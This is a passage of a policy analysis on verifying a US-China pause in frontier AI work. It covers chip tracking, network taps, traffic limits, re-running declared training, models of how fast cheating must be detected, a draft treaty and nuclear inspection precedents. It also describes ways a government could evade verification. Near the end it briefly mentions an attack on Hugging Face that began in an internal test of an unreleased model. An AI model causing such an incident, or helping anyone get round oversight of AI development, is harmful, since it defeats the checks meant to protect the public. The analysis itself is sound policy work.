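Congressional leaders have since agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence package, which has passed every year for half a century, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The bill is not yet law, and its final requirements might be weak. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post whose author disclaims legal expertise, examines the version that a House committee passed in March. That version would give the Commerce Department up to a year to impose a requirement, and would let it choose "periodic" audits instead of location signals. Rehman argues that audits should be random or at very short notice, because otherwise the owner can move incriminating equipment out before the auditors arrive.

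Even a strict version would cover only part of what a pause needs. It applies to exported American chips, so it would miss chips that stay in the United States and chips China makes for itself. It is also designed to detect smuggled chips, not banned uses. Its main value for a pause may be as a trial, and *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* gives this as a reason to test such methods on exports first.

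Confidential computing, a feature of Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips, could also provide evidence of what a chip is doing. It keeps data sealed during a computation and lets an outsider confirm which code ran. The non-profit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic have demonstrated a related arrangement, in which the parties inspect the code together and then run it on data that each keeps secret from the others. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, believes companies and regulators could use this approach at scale today. But confidential computing was designed for commercial customers, and Harack would not rely on it if the United States or China made a serious effort to break it.

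Governments would also have to trust chip manufacturers. Harack and colleagues explain that nobody can check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. China would have to take Nvidia's word that a chip contained no hidden functions, and the United States would have to take Huawei's. If states wanted chips with new features, manufacturers would need several years to design them and replace a meaningful share of the old ones.

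A quicker alternative is to put a small secure processor beside each AI chip, inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. The processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory for comparison with the declared job, or restrict which other chips it communicates with. The processor could be much simpler than an AI chip, so both sides could examine its design more thoroughly. Scher and Thiergart estimate that a version for checking location would take one to two years to develop and another to manufacture and fit to existing chips. Technicians would need physical access to every chip, and any chips missing from the registry would not get a processor. Each side would also worry that the other had put a back door in the enclosure.

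### Monitoring the network between chips

Chips that train a model together exchange large amounts of data, so the cables between them carry evidence of what they are doing. A network tap copies this traffic so that it can be compared with the declared work. The traffic can contain parts of the model, so Harack and colleagues propose that the tap output only cryptographic fingerprints, which both sides could check later in a neutral data centre.

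Operators could add network taps to existing data centres, though the strongest versions would need redesigned hardware next to the chips. Harack and colleagues think verification devices outside the chip might take as little as several months of focused work, but they acknowledge that the cost and difficulty of installing them widely are unknown. Baker and colleagues list the more basic problem of proving from the traffic that a cluster ran the declared job and nothing else.

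Engineers are now building prototypes. Amodo, a hardware company, is testing taps and the re-running of declared work on one rack of Nvidia H200s. Lucid Computing, a startup, has a test site with H100 servers, where a government-funded team controls the test plan and publishes the results, including failures. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes both projects but gives no results. Even if the methods worked fully on one rack, scaling them to a cluster of 100,000 chips would take much more work.

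A simpler method is to limit the traffic instead of analysing it. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing chips into groups of about 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones outside. A group could still answer customers' questions, because text needs little bandwidth, but groups could not efficiently train a large model together.

If each chip produces 1,000 tokens a second at four bytes a token, a group of 128 sends out about half a megabyte a second, well under a limit of 5 megabytes a second. In ordinary distributed training, the groups would need to share an update to the whole model after every step. For a model with 500 billion adjustable numbers at two bytes each, an update is a terabyte, which would take 2.3 days to send at that limit. Training steps normally take seconds, so this delay would make training impractical.

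Inspectors could verify the limit on communication between groups of chips with cameras and checks on network equipment, without seeing any code. Scher and Thiergart consider this one of the best options if states need verification soon. The limit's main weakness is that researchers are finding ways to train with less communication. If the groups compressed their updates a hundredfold and shared them only every few hours, each exchange would take about 33 minutes, a delay that a determined government could tolerate. The limit would also block some permitted work, such as generating video.

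### Re-running samples of declared work

A checker who wants to know what a declared job really was can repeat parts of it. Scher and Thiergart credit this approach to academic papers from 2021 and 2023. One of the 2023 papers, by the researcher Yonadav Shavit, proposed ways to verify rules on large training runs. For a training run, the approach has four steps:

1. The operator saves the model at regular intervals, along with the code, the data and every setting needed to reproduce the run. It gives the checker a fingerprint of each saved copy, so that it cannot change the record later.
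2. The checker picks some of the intervals at random.
3. A data centre that both sides trust loads the model from the start of an interval, repeats the training and compares the result with the model saved at the end.
4. The data centre reports whether the two match, and nothing else.

Suppose the operator in the 145-day example saves the model every 21 minutes, or about 10,000 times. If it has falsified its records for 5% of the intervals between saves, repeating 60 intervals chosen at random gives the checker a 95% chance of including at least one false one. Those 60 intervals are 0.6% of the run, and repeating them takes 3 × 10^24 FLOP. That would occupy 1,000 trusted chips for almost three months, or 10,000 for about nine days, so the neutral data centre could not be small.

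Re-running a developer's computation in a trusted data centre is the most informative of the methods, because it can also confirm the model's design and training data. But it requires a government to hand over code and weights that it may regard as among its most sensitive secrets, and no rival powers have yet built a data centre they both trust. Results may also differ slightly when different chips repeat the same calculation, so the checker has to accept small discrepancies, which a cheater might exploit. Baker and colleagues list detecting code and data designed to fool the test as an open problem.

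Re-running a declared job can show that it took place, but not that the chips did nothing else. For that, the operator has to account for the rest of the chips' time. Scher and Thiergart point out that this is difficult because chips often repeat calculations to save memory. A training run declared at 10^25 FLOP might take 1.5 × 10^25, so a third of the chips' work would be legitimate repetition. If a country with 300,000 chips claimed this overhead for all its jobs but had actually eliminated it, it would have the equivalent of 100,000 chips free for a secret run.

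### How long the methods would take to build

The table gives Scher and Thiergart's estimates. They date from November 2024 and assume strong political support.

| Method | Time to build | What the checker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Under 1 year | Records from owners and factories |
| Satellite search | Under 1 year | No cooperation |
| Inspections and chip counts | Under 1 year | Access to data centres |
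| Limits on traffic between groups of chips | Under 1 year | Control of network equipment, but no code |
| Jointly monitored gates | Under 2 years | A permanent presence at data centres |
| Location signals | 2 to 4 years | A secure key in each chip and an internet connection |
| Re-running samples of declared work | 1 to 5 years | Code, data and weights, in a trusted data centre |
| Secure processors for checking what chips do | 2 to 5 years | Physical access to each chip |

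In July 2025, Harack and colleagues similarly judged that states could not verify compliance with rules on data-centre computation if the rules were adopted immediately, but could after five years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues expect that a capable government could get around both on-chip and off-chip devices until substantial research has been done.

These times count from the start of serious work, so the passage of time since November 2024 does not by itself bring the methods closer. Amodo reports that leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government on 28 July 2026 to support tools for pacing. Public evidence of progress since then is still mostly at the scale of racks and demonstrations, so a pause starting in 2027 would have to rely mainly on the methods that take less than a year.

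### Training, serving customers and research

Several of these methods depend on telling training apart from inference, which means running a finished model, for instance to serve customers. Pretraining on thousands of chips is the easiest to identify because the chips must communicate so much. Power use is a weaker clue. Chips generating text often wait for data from memory, so they draw less power than during training. However, Scher and Thiergart think a government could disguise training as inference with an overhead of perhaps 20%, which would add about a month to the 145-day run.

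A checker could improve the odds by first establishing what permitted work looks like. An inspector would read the code while a data centre ran its usual models, and sensors would record the power use and network traffic. The sensors alone could then detect any large departure from that pattern. Scher and Thiergart estimate that this method would take less than two years to develop. The inspector would have to return whenever the operator made a major change, which could be often at a frontier developer.

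Reinforcement learning is harder to recognise because it looks much like serving customers. Under the traffic limit in the example, most of the chips could run the model on tasks and send the resulting text to a single group of chips, which would update the model. The limit would mainly delay sending the new weights back, by 2.3 days for each group. This would slow training but not stop it, particularly if the developer used each version of the model for longer.

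Distinguishing training from inference does not help much when the concern is AI doing research, because research agents also use inference and need far fewer chips than a large training run. If a chip produces 1,000 tokens a second and an agent needs 50, 100 chips can run 2,000 agents at once. By comparison, a few thousand people now do frontier AI research. The same 100 chips would take 400 years to complete the training run in the example, and they would fit in the container that satellites cannot tell apart from ordinary equipment. The agents would also need a copy of a capable model and more chips for their experiments, though many useful experiments need only a few chips.

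Most verification proposals do not try to cover small-scale activity. Baker and colleagues limit theirs to work that uses thousands of chips for several months, partly to avoid intruding on smaller users. They suggest that on-chip features and network taps might eventually verify smaller uses of frontier models, but doubt that power sensors could.

For a pause on AI research, it is more useful to check which model the chips in declared data centres are running. Amodo hopes to make it possible to prove that a developer's internal AI research uses a particular model that has passed agreed tests. A foreign checker could then confirm, without reading any model's output, that a new model was not running in the research cluster during a waiting period. Finding out what an older, permitted model was working on would still require checks on code and staff. The method would also not cover chips in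 an undeclared building, which other countries would have to find through supply-chain records, intelligence work or a whistleblower.

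## Calculating how much warning verification must give

Verification of a joint pause must reveal a breakout early enough for the other states to respond before the cheater gains a decisive lead. It cannot prove that everyone is complying, because states cannot rule out a hidden cluster of 10,000 chips. American officials thought about nuclear arms in a similar way. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) cites a 1989 assessment of how to verify START, a treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons. The assessment treated three tasks as separate: collecting information, judging whether any cheating mattered strategically, and having countermeasures ready in time.

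The calculation needs four quantities:

- **The lead** is how many months ago the leader was at the follower's present level. It helps to determine the catch-up time, which is how long a cheating follower would need to reach the level at which the leader stopped.
- **The time to detect** runs from the start of the breakout until the others have convincing evidence.
- **The time to respond** runs from that evidence until the others have restarted their own work.
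- **The gain from cheating** is how much more a successful breakout is worth to a country than continuing to comply.

The leader stays ahead if the time it takes to detect a breakout plus the time it takes to respond is shorter than the time a follower needs to catch up. If a follower needs nine months to catch up and the leader needs two months to respond, the leader has to detect the breakout in less than seven months.

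### Why a paused leader stays ahead longer than its lead suggests

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a leading country and a follower. The follower's speed is

own research + *δ* × (leader's capability − follower's capability).

The second term is diffusion, meaning everything the follower learns or copies from the leader. It closes a share *δ* of the gap each month. Diffusion can be fast. Epoch AI notes that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Chinese developers also use distillation, training their models on the output of American ones. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that this saves them scarce compute and that other Chinese developers can then distill from the resulting model.

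When the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to copy as it gets closer. If *u* is the ratio of diffusion to own research at the moment of the halt, and own research continues at a constant speed, then

catch-up time = ln(1 + *u*) / *δ*.

If a follower is six months behind and has been keeping pace, with 80% of its progress coming from diffusion, it at first continues at its usual speed. When half the gap is left, it has slowed to 60% of that speed, and near the end it moves at little more than 20%. It therefore takes 12 months to close the gap. A follower that relied entirely on its own research would take six.

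The 12-month catch-up time is an assumption. Gan takes it and the six-month lag from an example by the AI Futures Project, then calculates how much diffusion they imply, which is 81% in the full model.

### Why the time to respond shrinks during a pause

Both countries keep adding chips while they comply. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that research has diminishing returns to compute, so research capacity doubles every year. A follower that cheats late in the pause starts from the same capability as one that cheats early, but with more chips.

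| Month of the pause in which the follower starts to cheat | Catch-up time |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months |
| 6 | 10.3 months |
| 12 | 8.6 months |
| 18 | 7.1 months |
| 24 | 5.7 months |

Inspectors who can detect a breakout within ten months are therefore fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later, even though neither country's models have improved. If the agreement also stopped both countries from adding chips, the calculated catch-up time would stop falling.

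### When monitoring is worth its cost

Gan then calculates whether both countries would agree to pay for enough monitoring. Each country values survival at 1 and full strategic control at 4, and expects to get half of that control unless it cheats successfully. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both advance. Advancing costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. If both pause, each country gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5. Gan calculates the other payoffs the same way.

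| Outcome for a country | Value |
|---|---|
| It cheats and the other does not respond | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It waits while the other cheats | 0.6 |

Successful cheating gains a country 0.7, while getting caught costs it 1.5, because the other country restarts and both end up racing. Cheating stops being worthwhile if the chance of getting caught in time is at least 0.7/2.2, or 32%. With an average of *m* findings a month and *w* months to respond, that chance is 1 − e^(−*mw*), so deterrence requires

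*m* ≥ 0.383/*w*.

At the start of the pause *w* is 12 months, and one finding every 31 months on average is enough.

Each unit of *m* reduces each country's payoff by 27. Cooperating is worth 1.5 more than racing, so neither country will accept more than 1.5/27, or 0.056, findings a month. At that rate, monitoring deters cheating only if *w* is at least 0.383/0.056, or 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time falls below 6.9 months at month 18.9. Monitoring could still deter a breakout after that, but it would reduce each country's payoff by more than the agreement adds.

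Deterring a rational government takes much less monitoring than protecting the other side from a government that cheats anyway. At the minimum level needed for deterrence, a country that cheated would succeed 68% of the time. Cutting that to 10% at the start of the pause would take about 0.19 findings a month, more than three times the rate either country would pay for. Monitoring would have to be far cheaper than this example assumes to protect a government that doubts its rival's judgement.

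Deterrence also depends on the leader being willing to restart. In the example, the leader would restart because racing is worth 1.0 to it and waiting only 0.6. But Gan's underlying scenario puts the chance of catastrophe in a race at 80%, and at that level the leader would rather wait, so its threat to restart isn't credible. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race more survivable, and under that scenario's risks the agreement holds only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

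Warning can even do harm. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that a country that learns its rival is close to a decisive system may rush out an unsafe one of its own. The paper therefore proposes combining verification with some way of sharing the gains from such a system.

### What moves the 18.9 months

The example assumes that the planned pause lasts 36 months, the leader can respond immediately, and every finding is true and public. It also gives the follower a fixed 12 months to respond to a breakout by the leader. Gan varies many of the inputs.

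| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8, when the scheduled restart is so near that the game no longer applies |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| Responding takes one month | 14.8 |
| Responding takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research, and verify it | 25.5 |
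| The follower gets 41% of its progress from diffusion, not 81% | 2.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader and no diffusion | Never holds |
| The follower's time to answer a breakout by the leader also shrinks | 12.4 |
| AI takes 36 months, not 18, to go from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing scientists in every field | 19.1 |

The result depends most on the cost of monitoring and on how much the follower relies on diffusion, and nobody has measured either. The speed of AI progress, which people argue about most, has little effect on it.

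The table understates the doubt about two other assumptions. Gan assumes the follower can cheat with its whole research programme, but if inspectors were watching the declared data centres, a secret project would have only the chips it had managed to hide. It would therefore take longer to catch up, giving the others more time. Gan also treats overtaking the paused leader as decisive. In the simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day does overtake, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the most advanced level first, in month 39.6. The 18.9-month figure therefore applies only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself.

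This working paper has a single author, Gan, who used Claude to derive the algebra and write the code, then checked the output. Gan describes the dates as conditional on the inputs, not as estimates of how long a treaty would last. The finding that the window shrinks is more robust than the dates, because it holds in every variation Gan tries that has a window at all.

### How better methods erode a compute limit

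Gan's clock runs on the growing supply of chips. A fixed limit on compute also weakens as methods improve, even if nobody buys another chip. If efficiency rises *g*-fold a year, the time until a training run needs only a tenth of the compute is

ln 10 / ln *g* years.

This is about 2.1 years at a rate of threefold a year and 1.3 years at sixfold. Threefold is the 2024 estimate for pretraining, and sixfold lies between the two estimates for all stages of training, 3.5-fold and tenfold. The next table applies both rates to the earlier example, a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP that a government could finish within a year on about 40,000 hidden chips.

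| Yearly gain in efficiency | Chips needed after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Time until a tenth is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (pretraining, small models) | 27,000 | 18,000 | 12,000 | 5.7 years |
| 3-fold | 13,000 | 4,400 | 1,500 | 2.1 years |
| 6-fold | 6,700 | 1,100 | 190 | 1.3 years |
| 10-fold | 4,000 | 400 | 40 | 1 year |

If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls sixfold a year, then within two years a model that once required a cluster satellites would probably have spotted can be trained on one that looks like a supermarket from above. Developers could also make progress without breaking the limit. If the limit were 10^25 FLOP per run and the compute needed fell only threefold a year, a legal run after 2.1 years would produce a model that would have taken 10^26 FLOP at the start. To hold capability steady at that rate, the parties would have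 to cut the limit by two-thirds every year, and each cut would bring more owners of smaller clusters under inspection.

A pause that covers research as well as training would slow this erosion, because the gains come from research. Under Scher's more cautious guess about how well a research ban would work, methods would at first improve at 10% to 32% of their former pace. At those rates, a gain that used to take 2.1 years would take 6.6 to 21 years.

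Hidden AI research would have the opposite effect, and only the cheater would benefit. Suppose a secret group of AI agents doubled the usual pace of research, so that efficiency rose ninefold a year. After little more than a year, the cheater would need only a tenth of the original compute, but inspectors would still be looking for clusters of the original size. A small secret project might lack the chips to test its methods, but inspectors should not assume that a cheater is still using the methods that existed when the pause began.

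Better methods would also speed up Gan's clock. Compute in the example grows fourfold a year. If methods kept improving threefold a year despite the pause, effective compute would grow twelvefold a year, doubling about every 3.3 months. That is close to the case in which cooperation ends at month 10.9.

### How far apart the developers are

Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14. Most recent estimates are close to this. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind and reported that the gap was widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* points to an independent index that showed the gap holding steady. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites an Epoch AI estimate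 of six to seven months for GLM 5.3, and suggests that tighter controls on chips and distillation could widen the gap to nine. Amodei says American laboratories are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

Rankings and score gaps are poor substitutes for an estimate of the lag in months. Caixin Global (2026) reports that Stanford's 2026 AI Index put the best American and Chinese models 2.7% apart in performance. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July and ninth by September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

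Converting scores into time is also uncertain. Epoch AI reports that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have been four months behind closed ones on average since January 2026, with a gap of 8 points on its capability index. But the frontier has been gaining 14 points a year, and at that rate 8 points would take almost seven months. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute puts leading Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind, down from six to ten for most of 2025, though the institute tested only hacking tasks. This short lag matters for a breakout because a secret project could start from an open model without stealing or training anything.

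All these figures measure how long ago the leader reached the follower's current level, but a verifier needs to know how long the follower would take to catch up. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, that leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as Chinese ones. That alone should give them a lead of about 13 months, but distillation closes about half of it. If American developers stopped, Chinese ones might therefore need from seven months, at their present speed, to 13 or 14, if they had to make up the whole difference themselves. Gan's 12 months is near the top of that range.

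The next table shows how much the catch-up time depends on who is following. The first row applies Gan's formula to two American developers three months apart, with equal compute and no diffusion.

| Follower | Catch-up time at the start of a pause | After a year of the pause |
|---|---|---|
| Three months behind, equal compute | 2.6 months | 1.3 months |
| Six months behind, equal compute | 4.4 months | 2.4 months |
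| Six months behind, relying mostly on diffusion | 12.0 months | 8.6 months |

If the others need two months to agree on the evidence and restart, then in the case of the two American developers, inspectors would have less than three weeks to notice a breakout at the start of the pause. After a year, even immediate detection would be too late. METR's study of Anthropic took 11 weeks, about as long as the rival would need to catch up. A pause among American companies would therefore need continuous monitoring, with evaluators already inside each company.

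A cautious planner would start with a catch-up time of seven months between the United States and China, which leaves five months for detection. If the catch-up time shrank in the same proportion as in Gan's main example, about three months would be left after a year. Monthly inspections and quick access to whistleblowers might be fast enough, but an annual review would not be.

### Whether stopping alone hands over the lead

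*Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* (Qian) quotes Amodei's argument that Chinese projects will pull ahead if democracies slow down by more than their lead. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that President Trump opposes slowing down at all because "whoever wins AI wins". The case against slowing down is right about a country that stops indefinitely, because the follower would eventually overtake it through its own research, but it is much weaker for a short pause or a slowdown.

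ChinaTalk argues that Chinese developers gain a lot from following closely behind American ones. They distill new American models, copy proven methods, and buy training data more cheaply a few months later. If American companies held back their models for six more months, Chinese developers would have six months less progress to copy, and the real gap might barely change. Limits on American compute or automated research would shrink the American lead, but ChinaTalk does not expect them to eliminate it. However, its estimate of China's dependence is based on little evidence, and theft of weights or methods could continue during a pause.

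In Gan's model, the leader can stop capability research for 12 months before the follower overtakes it, but it can slow down for much longer. It normally uses half its compute for capability research, but 0.86% is enough to stay ahead because the follower's own research runs at only 13% of the leader's full speed. That percentage depends heavily on diffusion. If the follower's own research ran at 42% of the leader's full speed, as in one of Gan's variations, the leader would need to use about 9%.

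A leader can stay ahead and still be unsafe, because a tiny lead leaves almost no time to respond to anything. Gan also finds that some domestic rules increase the danger when the follower keeps racing. One such rule, similar to Amodei's waiting period but stricter, requires researchers to use a model from some months earlier. It lowers the chance of catastrophe from the leader's own AI from 75% to 68%, but raises the worldwide chance from 80% to 87% because it slows the leader most when both countries have their most dangerous systems.

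If only the leader pauses for 12 months and does safety research in that time, the worldwide figure falls from 80% to 29%, close to the 27% for a joint pause of the same length. However, this assumes that the first country to reach the most advanced level also ends the danger from the other country's AI. If the follower continues anyway, the leader's pause lowers the chance only from 99% to 94%.

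A bigger lead would allow more time. IFP recommends extending it with stricter controls on chips and distillation. Anthropic, which would benefit commercially, has claimed that such measures could produce a lead of 12 to 24 months. Gan estimates that halving diffusion would lengthen the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. But when Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough to start slowing down, nobody had a clear answer. Without a number, people can keep citing the need for a bigger lead as a reason to put off a pause.

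A company that pauses alone has much less time before rivals catch up than a country does. Its closest rivals are a few months behind, have similar compute and need little from it. Anthropic's six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead. Freedom Bunker notes that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

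## What states would have to put in place before a joint pause

If one country catches another breaking a pause, the two still need an agreed way to judge the evidence and respond. A government can impose such arrangements on companies at home, but the United States and China would have to create them together. So far they have created very little.

| What a joint pause needs | What exists in early December 2026 | What is missing |
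|---|---|---|
| The necessary parties | The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI safety | A commitment by either to limit development |
| A shared definition of the paused work | Proposals from researchers and companies | A definition that both governments accept |
| An inspecting body | National institutes that test models with developers' consent | Inspectors with a right to enter foreign data centres |
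| Protection of secrets | Company rules for outside evaluators, and prototype devices | Procedures that American and Chinese developers would both trust |
| An adjudicator | Proposals only | A panel that can rule within weeks |
| Responses to a violation | Sanctions and export controls that states use for other purposes | An agreed scale of responses |
| Legal cover for companies | An attempt by US senators to exempt AI companies from competition law | An exemption in force |
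| Conditions for ending | General suggestions | A test that both sides would accept |

### A draft treaty

The fullest design for a joint pause is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote in November 2025. The agreement would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, while letting people keep using today's models.

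Scher and colleagues propose that the United States and China form an Executive Council, and that a technical body track chips and coordinate inspections. They expect these two countries to bring in nearly all the others, partly because only members could own large numbers of AI chips or the equipment to make them. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea would be essential from the start, because Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips using Dutch machines and South Korean memory. Taiwan's status is delicate, so Scher and colleagues suggest modeling its participation on its nuclear arrangements. It is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it accepts inspections under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

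The draft defines the paused work mainly by training compute. The table shows its three limits and how long 16 H100s, running at about 40% of their top speed, would take to reach each one. Sixteen H100s is the largest cluster an owner could keep outside a monitored site.

| Limit | What it means | Time to reach it on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | Larger training runs need approval | 18 days |
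| 10^23 FLOP | No further training beyond this for models that predate the agreement | 6 months |
| 10^24 FLOP | No training run beyond this | 5 years |

The third limit would therefore be hard to break on a single unmonitored cluster, but the second would be easier, since someone could download an open model and spend six months improving it.

Under the agreement, an American and a Chinese inspector would both have to approve the training code for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, in writing and on site, before the run began. Developers could use only methods on an approved list. If they broke the limits without authorisation, the agreement would treat their work as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever they had intended. Any pause could usefully copy that rule, because inspectors can check a run's size much more easily than its purpose.

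The thresholds would soon need revising. Scher and colleagues chose 10^24 FLOP partly because it was below the 3 × 10^24 used to train DeepSeek-V3, a model close to the state of the art in mid-2025. If better methods cut the compute needed to a third each year, a training run at the limit would match DeepSeek-V3 after one year. The draft therefore also restricts research on better methods. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could change a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

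Participating states would have 120 days to find every cluster of more than 16 H100s and move it to a declared site. They would update the chip register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. The 120-day deadline looks optimistic, because Epoch AI could trace few of the world's frontier chips to a particular facility. A legal duty to report chips would help, but states would still need another way to find chips whose owners wanted to hide them.

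A more basic problem is that the voting rules, taken alone, would let either country veto an inspection of its own data centre. The council would approve challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspected sites, and its decisions would require both countries' consent. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which Scher and colleagues cite as their model for these visits, an inspection instead goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's executive council vote within 12 hours to stop it.

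Requiring both countries' consent makes more sense for ending the pause, because neither could surprise the other by declaring the danger over. But either could also prolong the pause for its own advantage, since it could easily dispute whether the suggested conditions for lifting it had been met. These include a multi-year record of solving problems in alignment research, a consensus that the methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a globally monitored project to develop further systems.

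Members would respond to a violation with diplomacy and sanctions, and could then disrupt the project. This might work against a small state, but disrupting a project in the United States or China could start a war. If one of those two countries broke the pause, the more realistic response would be for the other to resume its own work. Both would need to know in advance what evidence would justify resuming, or one could use a weak accusation as an excuse to restart.

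Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement doesn't exist. They propose working towards it in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures.

### What arms inspectors counted

Scientific American reports that Anthropic cites agreements on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model for a pause. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged lists of their missiles, launchers and bases, and inspectors visited the sites to check the lists. Each side could also make up to 185 short-notice inspections over 13 years, with the annual limit falling from 20 to 15 and then to 10. The two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles by mid-1991.

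Periodic inspections were enough for missiles, because a country would struggle to build and empty a missile base between visits without satellites noticing. An AI developer could run a forbidden experiment in four days and leave no visible sign, so inspectors would need continuous logs as well as visits.

Inspectors also lived beside one missile factory in each country. The Soviet factory, at Votkinsk, made a permitted missile whose first stage closely resembled that of a banned one. American inspectors watched the gates day and night, measured what came out and could X-ray it. Inspectors of data centres would have a similar problem distinguishing training from running models for customers, but they could not rely on watching the gates, because a trained model can be sent out over a network.

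Anthropic is right that the nuclear regimes took decades to develop, but the United States set up its inspection agency for the INF Treaty in January 1988 and had inspectors at work in July. Agreeing on what to inspect took much longer. Talks began in 1981, broke down in 1983, resumed in 1985 and produced a treaty in December 1987. Negotiators could also rely on satellites that had photographed missile sites since the 1960s. Governments could probably hire AI inspectors within a year too, but they lack equally mature tools for seeing what chips are doing.

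Before a joint pause, the parties would need to name a technical panel to settle accusations of cheating, give it a deadline of a few weeks, and decide what happens if its members disagree. The INF Treaty shows how long such a dispute can last. Its inspections ended in 2001, but its ban on missiles remained in force. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it, the treaty's joint commission could not settle the matter, and the United States withdrew in 2019. In a pause, a party that started behind and cheated might catch up in seven months, so the others could not wait five years for an answer.

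Nuclear safeguards check that states do not divert civilian material to weapons. IAEA inspectors audit a plant's accounts, measure samples of its material, and install seals and cameras. They look for the loss of a "significant quantity", which for plutonium is 8 kilograms. If the material is ready to go into a weapon, they aim to detect the loss within about a month. A pause would need similar figures for how many missing chips would matter and how soon inspectors must notice the loss.

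A pause that began by checking only declared data centres would have the same weakness that Iraq exploited in nuclear inspections. The IAEA's powers grew slowly. Governments approved its founding statute in 1956, the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970, and the standard agreement for inspecting its members followed in the early 1970s. Inspectors concentrated on the material that states declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, they learned that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme, partly at a site they regularly visited. In 1997 the IAEA adopted a stronger agreement that gives inspectors wider access to undeclared activities, but states can choose whether to sign it.

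Nuclear safeguards are a better precedent for tracking chips than for tracking models. Stealing plutonium leaves a shortfall in the accounts, but copying a model's weights leaves the original in place. Chips still differ from plutonium, because the number of chips that matters falls whenever methods improve, while the quantity of plutonium that matters has stayed the same for decades.

### Laws that governments and companies need at home

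If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to stop training, they would be competitors jointly limiting what they produce, which American and European law generally prohibits. US senators tried to add an antitrust exemption for AI to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). An American exemption would not protect the companies from European regulators, so they would need legal protection in Europe too.

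A government could avoid much of the antitrust problem by ordering the halt, because a company that obeys the law is not conspiring with its rivals. Voluntary cooperation also has a precedent from the COVID-19 pandemic, when the US government used a Defense Production Act procedure that gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they coordinate under its supervision. Any exemption for a pause should cover only the halt and the information needed to verify it. Otherwise, companies could use meetings about the pause to fix prices or shut out a smaller rival.

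A government also needs the power to stop its own companies before it can promise another state that they will stop. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes a proposal that would let the US Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident. The proposal covers systems that cost more than $100 million to train. A company that defied an emergency order could face penalties of up to $20 million a day, or $7.3 billion a year. A trillion-dollar company might accept losing less than 1% of its value each year in exchange for a decisive lead.

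The bill also covers only systems that companies offer to others, and it excludes incidents during structured testing. It probably would not have applied to the attack on Hugging Face, which began in an internal test and involved an unreleased model. A pause law would need to cover internal use and training, where self-improvement happens.

A formal treaty would need a president willing to sign it and the votes of 67 US senators. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the November elections left Democrats with 56 of the 100 seats, so even a united party would need 11 more votes. An executive agreement would avoid the Senate vote, but the next president could abandon it more easily, and China would have to take that into account.

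### What governments have agreed so far

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that the Accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Amodei sees it as support for steps similar to embedded evaluators. But the Accord is voluntary, none of its reported terms limits training or research, and it does not apply to Chinese developers.

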